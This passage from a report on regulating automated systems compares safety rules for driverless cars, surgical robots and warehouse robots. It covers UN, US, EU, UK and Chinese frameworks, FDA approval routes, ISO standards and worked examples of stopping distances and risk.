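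Each vehicle must have a data recorder that stores safety-related data about the automated driving system. According to Sidley, the maker must also provide the data in standard formats, protect it from tampering and supply the information needed to interpret it.

#### The competent-driver benchmark

The car must perform at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which makers explain how they determine and apply this level of safety. They may compare the car with a model of a human driver or look at the car's behaviour, and the guidance does not rank one approach above the other.

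The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a careful driver takes one second to react and brakes as hard as the car. That driver has to pass the van at 38 km/h to be able to stop in 20 metres. One maker might program its car to pass at the same speed. Another might argue that its car is just as safe at 46 km/h, because it reacts in half a second and can still stop in 20 metres. But if the pedestrian steps out only 8 metres ahead, a situation the second maker left out, its car hits them at 43 km/h, while the human driver hits them at 38 km/h.

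#### Two legal instruments

The framework consists of two documents with largely the same technical content. The Global Technical Regulation, now numbered 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. The World Forum has established it, but it doesn't bind carmakers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, a country that finds it cannot adopt the regulation must tell the World Forum why. Countries can set stricter rules.

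UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries applying the regulation recognise one another's approvals. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement.

As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, starting a six-month objection period. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. Any party that objects, or gives notice that it won't begin applying the regulation on that date, will not be bound by it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which doesn't fit the treaty timetable for Regulation 185.

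#### Unfinished parts

Governments are already preparing changes to the rules. A new working group starts work in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance on applying the rules could be approved in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

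In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessors, and some instructions match no requirement. Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a network's decision or find the cause of an accident. The rules may therefore come to cover the car's internal workings in more detail, at least for cars without an explicit model that an assessor can examine.

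The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through a company's procedures for data, training, testing and updates, without specific tests for AI or a new approval for each updated model. This would suit makers that update their software often. But it would rely more on procedures, and even a careful procedure can produce a network that drives worse than the one it replaced.

### Self-certification in the United States

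American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and do not need approval before selling them. By law, these standards must be specific and objective. They cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Sidley notes that the US has no federal regulation of automated driving comparable to the EU's. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to show the federal government how its car would approach a parked van. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate safety defects and order recalls after vehicles are on the road.

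#### Zoox and Tesla

Many of the federal standards assume that a car has a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes research on how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first certified the vehicle on its own, which led NHTSA to open an inquiry. In August 2025 NHTSA closed the inquiry and granted an exemption that let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle on public roads.

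Carrying paying passengers in such a vehicle requires a different exemption, which the law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. The maker can qualify by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

Tesla self-certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators will examine the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Its stated subject is certification, so even a result in Tesla's favour would provide little evidence of how well the Cybercab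 predicts what pedestrians will do.

#### Planned rules on driving behaviour

NHTSA intends to test driving behaviour directly. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. Morrison wants makers to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. The agency will first ask for comments and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The plan follows incidents in which Waymo cars drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses. NHTSA is also removing obstacles for makers, and in June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that humans will never drive.

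The US Department of Transportation included the competency standards in a national strategy published on the day of the Cybercab launch. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the department calls them the first of their kind. The strategy also aims for clearer regulation, wider commercial use and routes that work consistently across state lines.

NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance. An earlier version listed 12 subjects for companies to consider and encouraged them to publish "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments". The new version may include chapters on safety cases, management systems and driving competencies. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

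Congress could change the system sooner. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. Sidley describes it as an attempt to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

#### California's permits

For now, states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the vehicles for public use. To get a permit for public use, a company must describe the ODD, certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it, summarise its testing and certify that it considers the car safe. The car must also store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. To charge for rides, the company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission,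 which requires a plan for protecting passengers.

California officials can refuse a permit before a driverless car carries passengers, a power that NHTSA lacks. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in April 2025 would also ask applicants for a safety case. Since July 2026, a state law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, as there is no driver to fine.

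### Approval in the EU, Britain and China

The EU requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before sale. Its rules combine performance requirements and tests with documents from the maker. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the systems are too complex to assess through tests alone, so the maker must also show that its system is free of unreasonable risk to passengers and other road users.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard close to the UN's. Evidence may also have to come from the place where the vehicle will operate. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, argues that much of the testing should be done on the actual route, so a maker could not test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then get approval for Milton Keynes.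 This is a sensible precaution given the theory, since a machine can succeed in one place without learning the causal relationships that matter in another.

China supported the UN framework and has prepared its own national regulation. A Chinese representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national rules follow the draft Global Technical Regulation but add more detailed provisions. The added detail may leave makers with less to decide.

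### Do makers set their own bar?

Critics of safety cases object that the maker both sets the safety claim and supplies the evidence for it. In the parked-van example, the maker chose the 20-metre distance, the human driver used for comparison and the tests. Its car could meet the claim in full and still hit a pedestrian at 43 km/h.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A robotaxi company that has spent billions on its software might easily make the same assumption about its cars.

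The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, supports safety cases but wants more outside scrutiny. It asked NHTSA to require advance approval, independent third-party review, regular updates and a public summary that protects confidential information. The UN rules provide for audits and assessment by the authority, so the maker is not the only one judging its work. However, an assessor who accepts the maker's figure of 20 metres may miss the main weakness, even after checking everything else correctly.

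Carmakers and their suppliers reply that the UN approach combines high safety with room for innovation. Their associations pointed out in June 2026 that it builds on established international standards. A good technical reply to the critics is that makers can prepare for a fixed test. If every car faces the same dummy beside the same van, engineers can tune the software for that scene, and a pass is weak evidence of how the car will handle other scenes. A safety case at least requires the maker to explain why its tests represent the streets where the car will drive.

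The reply is persuasive about test methods but much less so about the level of safety. A regulator could let the maker choose its sensors, software and tests while specifying how close the pedestrian may be, how quickly the comparison driver reacts and what collision speed is acceptable. NHTSA's planned competency tests could supply some of these figures for the United States. The UN framework does not yet supply them. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

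## What regulators require of surgical robots

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise a surgical robot before it can be sold in the United States. The maker must show that the robot is safe and effective for a stated use, or as safe and effective as a device already on sale. Comparison with an existing device works well for a robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements, but much less well for one that determines how hard to pull. The law does not require a surgical robot to contain a world model.

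### Routes to the American market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. How a maker applies to sell a device depends on its class and on whether similar products exist.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Usual evidence for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is legally on sale | The robot is "substantially equivalent" to that device, known as the predicate | Bench tests, software records and trials by surgeons on models, animals or cadavers; sometimes data from patients |
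| De Novo classification | No suitable predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate | General rules for devices, plus special ones for this type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | The same kinds of test, often with data from patients |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | The robot is safe and effective in its own right | Clinical trials and an inspection of manufacturing |

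Most surgical robots go through the FDA's 510(k) clearance process, which does not guarantee better outcomes for patients, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *FDA Approved Surgical Robots*. A new robot must have the same intended use as its predicate, the legally marketed device it is compared with. Its technology can differ if the differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker's data show that the robot performs as well as the predicate.

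De Novo is for new types of device, whether or not they are autonomous. In July 2026 the FDA used it to authorise Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, a robot built into the operating table, for general surgery that includes appendectomies (BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026)). The surgeon controls Ottava from a console. A device authorised through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later ones.

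Premarket approval has the strictest requirements, but even a clinical trial can miss an uncommon failure. Suppose serious tears happen in 1% of operations by surgeons and 2% of operations by a robot. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### When the robot chooses the pull

A maker might add automated tissue retraction to an arm that surgeons already control by hand, and name the hand-controlled version as the predicate. Both versions are for the same operations. An important question for the older version is whether the instrument follows the surgeon's movements promptly and without shaking, which engineers can check on a bench by comparing its commanded and actual positions. For the new version, the FDA also needs to know whether the software correctly predicts tension in tissue unlike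 any in its training data. The older version makes no such predictions, so its test results provide no benchmark for them.

The FDA could decide that this raises a different question of safety and refuse 510(k) clearance, in which case the maker would need De Novo classification or premarket approval. The maker might reply that the robot should be compared with surgeons, who also misjudge tissue. That seems fair, but a 510(k) compares one device with another, and the maker would need good figures on how often surgeons pull too hard.

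Even after authorising one retraction robot, regulators would have difficulty comparing the next one with it. Two arms that position instruments equally well on a bench will probably do so in a patient, but two networks with the same average accuracy may fail on different tissue, one where it is scarred and the other where it is inflamed. A useful comparison would have to specify the tissues. In a 2025 white paper, SAGES, an American society of surgeons, argues more generally that regulators designed the device classes for products with fixed functions.

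### How much authorised robots do by themselves

So far the problem has arisen with few robots, because nearly all authorised robots leave the decisions to a surgeon. Researchers who searched the FDA's databases in December 2023 found 49 surgical robots that had reached the market since 2015. On a scale much like the surgical scale described earlier, they placed 42 robots at level 1, where the robot guides or steadies the surgeon's movements, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning, although makers advertised more of them as using it.

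Some of the more autonomous surgical robots cut bone for joint replacements. The surgeon approves a plan based on a scan, and the robot mills the bone to match. Bone hardly changes shape under the cutter, so if the limb stays still, the scan remains a good guide throughout. Soft tissue moves as soon as an instrument touches it, so a good record in bone surgery is weak evidence that a robot can predict how bowel will stretch.

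The total has since grown to more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a December 2026 report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. That figure has no breakdown by autonomy and may use a different definition of a robot, so it can't show whether the typical level of autonomy has risen since 2023. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that surgeons still control operations in hospitals and that a robot has completed a complex procedure on experimental tissue.

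Robotic surgery is common enough for rare errors to matter. Surgeons used da Vinci robots, made by the market leader Intuitive, in over 3.1 million procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. If all those robots had an automated function that injured one patient in 100,000, it would injure about 31 patients a year.

### Guidance on robots and on AI

The FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on surgical robots in late September 2026. Its subjects include stability, system delays, control of instrument motion, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). These suit a robot that follows a surgeon's hands. The draft covers robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robots, although the FDA notes that parts of it may be relevant to them (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight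 for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). Software that retracts tissue while a surgeon watches is both supervised and partly autonomous, so its maker would have to ask the FDA whether the draft covers it.

The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 to improve the agency's understanding of the benefits and risks of autonomous robots. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a research agency in the same department as the FDA, is already offering up to $175.3 million over five years for work that includes autonomous robots to treat strokes.

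AdvaMed, the American device makers' association, wants the FDA's draft guidance to be more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. Industry and patient groups have also raised questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations (RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). The answers will matter a great deal to the maker of a retraction robot, because its software can make mistakes on simulators and animal tissue without hurting a patient.

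In January 2025, the FDA issued a separate draft guidance on AI in medical devices of every kind. The 67-page draft contains recommendations on managing data, risks and the user interface throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The FDA had not finalised it by October 2026, when it made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months, along with the guidance on surgical robots (Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final FDA guidance isn't binding, and a maker can use another method that satisfies the law.

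In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do (Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026)). Makers would need more evidence as either rating rose. Automated retraction would rate fairly high on both, but the proposal would cover it only if the robot used generative AI. The paper is neither guidance nor policy (Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*).

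Some FDA pages now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" because of a presidential order. The new term does not mean that a device is more capable.

### Updating a learned model

A maker will want to retrain its tissue model as recordings accumulate. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new application, but a predetermined change control plan lets the FDA agree to certain changes in advance. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A maker can include a plan in an application by any of the three routes (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

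The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on benefits and risks (Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For a retraction robot, the maker might propose retraining the model on new recordings of the same operation while keeping the same cameras and force limit. It would commit to testing each version on patients whose recordings were not used in training. It would also consider whether improving predictions for fatty tissue might make predictions for scarred tissue worse. Letting the robot cut as well as pull would fall outside such a plan and need a new application.

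Whether an update makes the robot safer can depend on which test the maker chooses. Here are invented results for 10,000 recorded pulls, 200 of which caused excessive tension.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive tension that the model failed to predict | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Errors on the other pulls | 500 of 9,800 | 400 of 9,800 |
| All errors | 520 (5.2%) | 430 (4.3%) |

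The new model is more accurate overall than the old one but misses 50% more dangerous pulls. If the plan requires only that total errors fall, the maker can install the update without another review. The FDA therefore needs to require a separate limit on missed dangers when it agrees to the plan.

American law prevents one kind of gradual drift. A competitor that uses the robot as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with a version later changed under a plan.

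### Standards for risk, software and autonomy

Makers support their applications by following international standards, many of which the FDA recognises. None of the four main ones for surgical robots specifies how accurately a robot must predict tissue behaviour.

**ISO 14971** sets out how to manage the risks of a medical device. The maker identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces it, judges what remains and keeps checking after sale. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, which the standard's annex splits into two parts:

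P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then causes harm. Suppose the software overstretches tissue in one pull in 500, and one in 20 of those pulls causes a tear. The chance of a tear is then one in 10,000 per pull, or about 2% over an operation with 200 pulls.

The standard covers hazards that arise in normal operation as well as those caused by faults, so it includes problems that carmakers handle under a separate standard, ISO 21448. It clearly covers a wrong prediction by software that has no fault. But the maker decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the standard provides no method for estimating P₁ in tissue that is new to the model. In 2023 AAMI, an American standards body for medical technology, published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guidance covers hazards including unsuitable data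 and excessive trust in a device.

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. A safer design comes first, then protective measures such as an automatic force limit, and finally warnings and training. A fixed force limit is easy to check but hard to choose, because liver tolerated far less force than intestine in the animal experiments mentioned earlier. A limit low enough for liver could leave the robot unable to hold intestine. A limit that varies with the tissue depends on the software recognising the tissue correctly.

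**IEC 62304** covers how a company develops and maintains medical software. The strictest of its three classes is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, which probably includes automated retraction. Engineers write down requirements, design the software to meet them, test it and control later changes. This process is good at catching programming errors, such as one that swaps left and right. But a network can pass every test and still predict badly on scarred tissue if nobody wrote a requirement for it. The 2006 edition and its 2015 amendment contain nothing specific to trained networks.

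**IEC 80601-2-77** adds requirements for robotic surgical equipment to the general electrical and mechanical safety rules for medical equipment. It covers hazards such as unintended movement of an instrument. The maker must identify the robot's essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. A maker could include the prediction of tissue tension among these functions and set limits for it, but the standard gives no numerical limit. Tests under the standard provide better evidence that the arm carries out commands correctly than that the commands are appropriate.

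**IEC TR 60601-4-1** is a technical report that gives guidance on medical equipment with some autonomy but sets no requirements. One method it describes is to divide a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and then to identify whether a person or the machine does each part. In retraction, the software might monitor the tissue, propose several pulls, choose one and move the arm. A world model affects the proposals and the choice. This breakdown shows the maker where a wrong prediction could affect the task, but not how likely one is.

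### Approval in the European Union

In the EU, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Before the robot goes on sale, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the maker's quality procedures, technical documents and clinical evidence. The maker must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and must monitor the robot once it is on sale. The MDR has no direct counterpart to 510(k), but a maker can use clinical data from an equivalent device if it shows that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically similar. Software that chooses its own pulling movements would make that similarity harder to show, too.

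The EU's AI Act also applies. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, use suitable and representative training data, keep records, achieve appropriate accuracy and provide for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and stop it. The Act sets no numerical accuracy requirement for predicting how tissue will behave.

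In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the start of these duties for AI in medical devices by a year, from 2 August 2027 (Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026)) to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An important reason for the delay was that many of the standards needed to apply the rules did not yet exist (Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025)). The Act also exempts systems put on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Retraining a tissue model might count as such a change, which gives makers a reason to keep an older model in place.

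The amendment gave industrial AI an exemption but kept medical devices in the high-risk category (MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands*, 2026). MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, wanted makers to meet the AI requirements through the MDR alone. Baker McKenzie agrees that the MDR already has most of the necessary mechanisms, but accepts that the AI Act deals more explicitly with training data and bias. For a robot that learns how tissue behaves, more explicit rules would help most on training data. A separate European Commission proposal, still under negotiation in spring 2026, would take medical devices out of the high-risk regime (DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*).

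### Can a supervising surgeon step in?

Supporters of gradual automation argue that a surgeon watching the robot is an adequate safeguard. The surgeon is an expert, has a magnified view and can stop the machine. Surgery also allows more time than driving, because the robot can move slowly and pause between steps.

How much time the surgeon has depends on the tissue. Let k be its stiffness, meaning the extra tension for each millimetre of stretch, and v the speed of the pull. If the surgeon can first see trouble at a tension F₁ and the tissue tears at F₂, the time available is

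t = (F₂ − F₁) / kv

In an invented example, a robot pulls on tissue at 5 millimetres per second. The tissue has a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, shows the first visible sign of a problem at 2 newtons and tears at 5 newtons. The surgeon has 1.2 seconds between the sign and the tear. Allowing one second to notice and react, as for the careful driver earlier, leaves 0.2 seconds for the robot to stop. In scarred tissue that is twice as stiff, the surgeon has only 0.6 seconds, so the tissue tears. Slowing the pull to 2 millimetres per second would raise this to 1.5 seconds, but the robot would have to slow down before anyone saw a problem. If its model underestimates the stiffness, the robot may both pull too far and leave the surgeon too little time to correct it.

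Cutting can be worse, because a blade moving at 10 millimetres per second reaches a blood vessel 3 millimetres away in 0.3 seconds, and there may be no visible sign before the damage. Intuitive's newest robot, the da Vinci 5, can let surgeons feel force through its controls, but a surgeon who is only watching an automated pull may not be holding the controls.

The surgeon may also miss the robot's mistakes, because people are poor at watching for rare errors by a machine that is usually right. On the figures used for ISO 14971, the robot overstretches tissue about twice in every five operations, and the surgeon has to notice those two pulls among 1,000. The FDA has asked whether AI that carries out several steps by itself needs additional evaluation because it leaves fewer opportunities for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for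 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Supervision is a more convincing safeguard when the surgeon approves a plan before the robot moves. The surgeon can take a minute to examine a proposed cut and reject it if it crosses a visible vessel. This works well for bone, which stays much as it appears in the plan. In soft tissue, the plan may be out of date after the first pull on the tissue, and the surgeon can't see a vessel hidden beneath the surface any better than the camera can.

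A maker that relies on the surgeon should therefore measure how well supervision works. It could ask surgeons to oversee a simulated robot that occasionally pulls too hard, without telling them when, and count how many of those pulls they stop in time. If they prevented half the tears, the risk in the earlier example would fall from about 2% of operations to about 1%.

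## What regulators require of warehouse robots

Unlike a surgical robot, which has to touch the patient, a warehouse robot can often do its job with nobody nearby. For decades, safety engineers relied on this by putting the robot arm behind a fence and fitting the gate with a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. Where goods pass in and out, they used a light curtain, a row of infrared beams. If a person breaks a beam, a safety controller stops the arm.

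None of this depends on the robot's predictions. A robot relying on the box-picking simulator described earlier, in which a large carton weighs about 18 grams, could knock down every stack inside the fence without hurting anyone. The stop function does have to work, and engineers rate it by how often it might fail dangerously. A common rating for robots, performance level d, means between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours. A thousand robots running 5,000 hours a year each would have between 0.5 and 5 such failures a year, and a failure would injure someone only if a person was in the way. The rating doesn't cover wrong judgements about a stack of boxes, and it doesn't need to while a fence keeps people away from the robot.

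### Robots outside the fence

The danger zone around a mobile robot moves with it. Usually a laser scanner near the floor sweeps the area around the robot, and the safety controller slows or stops the robot when anything enters that area. The scanner doesn't have to recognise a person or predict where they will go. Unlike a fence, though, it protects people only if the robot can stop within the scanned distance, which depends partly on the robot's load. Stanford Law School notes that payload, delays and sensor placement can all change the consequences of the same model output, so safety depends on the whole machine and its workspace.

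Learned grasping creates a different problem, because stopping the robot does not stop a box that is already falling. A box takes about 0.64 seconds to fall 2 metres. If a badly chosen pull brings a stack down into an aisle, it can endanger a person there even if the robot kept its distance and stopped on time. Site designers can keep workers away from where the boxes could fall, limit the stack's height or put up a barrier. Without these measures, safety depends on the software correctly predicting which boxes will fall.

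### Who verifies what

The standards divide the work between the company that makes the robot and the integrator, the company that installs it for a particular job. None requires either company to hire an outside assessor, though a law or a customer may.

| Standard | Machine | What to verify | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | The robot arm by itself | Stopping time and distance; reliability of the safety functions | Robot manufacturer |
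| ISO 10218-2:2025 | The finished cell, with gripper, goods and safeguards | That the safeguards deal with every hazard in the risk assessment | Integrator |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless trucks | Braking, stability and detection of people; clearances along the route | Truck manufacturer; whoever prepares the site |
| R15.08-1:2020 and R15.08-2:2023 | Mobile robots, including those with arms | Part 1: the robot's safety functions; Part 2: the installed system | Manufacturer for Part 1; integrator for Part 2 |
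| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Robots that balance actively | Not yet settled | Robot manufacturer |

Part 1 of ISO 10218 treats the robot as what ISO (2025) calls an incomplete machine, because an arm can't do a task until it has a gripper and something to pick up. Part 2 covers the finished cell from integration to maintenance and decommissioning (ISO, 2025). The new editions spell out requirements for functional safety (the reliability of functions such as the protective stop) that earlier editions only implied, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). They also add cybersecurity and include rules on people and robots sharing a space, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066 (The Robot Report). The American version of the standard is R15.06.

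An integrator who follows Part 2 has to consider what happens if the gripper drops a box. The standard includes no test of how well learned software predicts the behaviour of a stack of boxes, so the integrator has to devise one or add a barrier.

Under ISO 3691-4, the manufacturer tests whether a truck detects people by using two cylinders. One is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long and lies on the floor. The other is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall and stands upright, roughly like a leg. The test is easy to repeat, and its results are hard to dispute. But it provides little evidence about whether the truck would detect a person leaning into its path from a ladder, because the person's feet may be outside the scanned area.

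R15.08, an American series of standards from the industry association A3, sorts mobile robots into three types: a plain mobile base, a base with an attachment such as a conveyor, and a base with an arm. An arm that is safe on a fixed stand can tip a mobile base over when it reaches out with a heavy box. It can also reach beyond the area the floor-level scanner covers. A company that tests the arm and the base separately could miss both problems.

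ISO has a working draft of its own standard for industrial mobile robots in workplaces closed to the public. The draft excludes driverless trucks, which are covered by ISO 3691-4, and balancing robots, which are covered by ISO 25785-1.

#### Robots that fall over when they stop

A two-legged robot falls when it loses power, whereas brakes hold a fixed arm's joints in place. A falling robot that is 1.7 metres tall can hit a person standing 1.7 metres away. The British standards body BSI explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around.

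ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels and arms that use active control to stay upright, and by June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage (ISO). Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, which points to completion in 2028. The European version excludes the hazards of working in freezers, according to the German standards body's page on it (DIN, *prEN ISO 25785-1*), so the standard will not suit every warehouse.

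For a humanoid, a safe stop may mean standing still under power. The balance software often predicts how the robot's body will move, so stopping safely can depend on a model. This makes a humanoid a much bigger departure from robots kept behind fences than a mobile base with a scanner is.

### A worked protective distance

The rules that came from ISO/TS 15066 include speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can get too close. ISO wrote them for arms, but the same sum works for a mobile robot. If the robot brakes steadily, the protective distance is

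S = v_h(T_r + T_b) + v_r T_r + v_r²/2a + C

The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. The next two are how far the robot travels while reacting and while braking. C is a margin for errors in measuring both positions and for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. If the system does not measure the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 metres per second, the speed of someone walking briskly straight towards the robot.

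Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Braking takes one second (T_b = v_r/a). With 0.25 metres of margin, the distance is 3.22 metres.

| | Light load, dry floor | Heavy load, dry floor | Light load, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rate | 1.5 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Person's travel | 1.92 m | 3.52 m | 2.72 m |
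| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.75 m | 1.50 m | 1.13 m |
| Margin | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| **Protective distance** | **3.22 m** | **5.57 m** | **4.40 m** |

In the second column, the load doubles the total mass, so the same braking force slows the robot half as quickly. In the third, grip limits the braking. If the braked wheels carry half the weight and the coefficient of friction on the wet floor is 0.2, the robot can't decelerate faster than about 1 metre per second squared, whatever it weighs. In both cases the person's travel grows more than the robot's, because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. The margin would also have to grow if the load stuck out beyond the robot or partly blocked the scanner.

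The formula assumes the person moves in the worst direction rather than predicting where they will go, although someone who runs will exceed the assumed speed. But it does rely on a prediction of the robot's braking. If the scanner is set for a light load and the robot is carrying a heavy one, the robot could still be moving at about 0.8 metres per second when it meets a person walking towards it. With the heavy load, 3.22 metres would be enough only if the robot travelled at no more than 0.9 metres per second.

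Engineers can avoid relying on the robot's estimate of its load by always using the distance for the heaviest load. This is safer, but the robot will stop more often, and a busy aisle may not have 5.57 metres of clear space. The owner then has an incentive to let software adjust the distance, which would make the software's estimate of mass and grip part of the safety function.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

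The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from the German accident insurers, explains that makers will have no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two. Dealers may still sell machines that reached the market before that date.

For most machines, the maker assesses the risks and declares that the machine meets the requirements. The requirements for mobile robots correspond closely to the worked example. An autonomous machine has to work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. It has to brake safely under every load, speed, slope and ground condition that the maker allows. A maker could therefore exclude wet floors, but would have to tell the buyer. Where the machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor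 may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run when the supervision function is off.

#### Safety functions that learn

As with surgical robots, a notified body has to examine some of the software. European Union rules require this for safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A safety function serves a protective measure, and its failure could increase the risk. A neural network that detects people and triggers a stop clearly performs a safety function. A second network in the same robot that decides which box to pull probably does not, because its purpose is to move boxes, even though its mistake could bring down a stack. The maker still has to prevent risks from falling objects, but can assess the second network without a notified body.

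The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". One reading limits it to software that keeps learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, also includes networks that stopped learning before sale, because training shaped their behaviour. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in this broader reading, but the reading also makes more sense for safety. A network that has stopped learning can fail to detect a person in unfamiliar clothing just as easily as one that is still learning.

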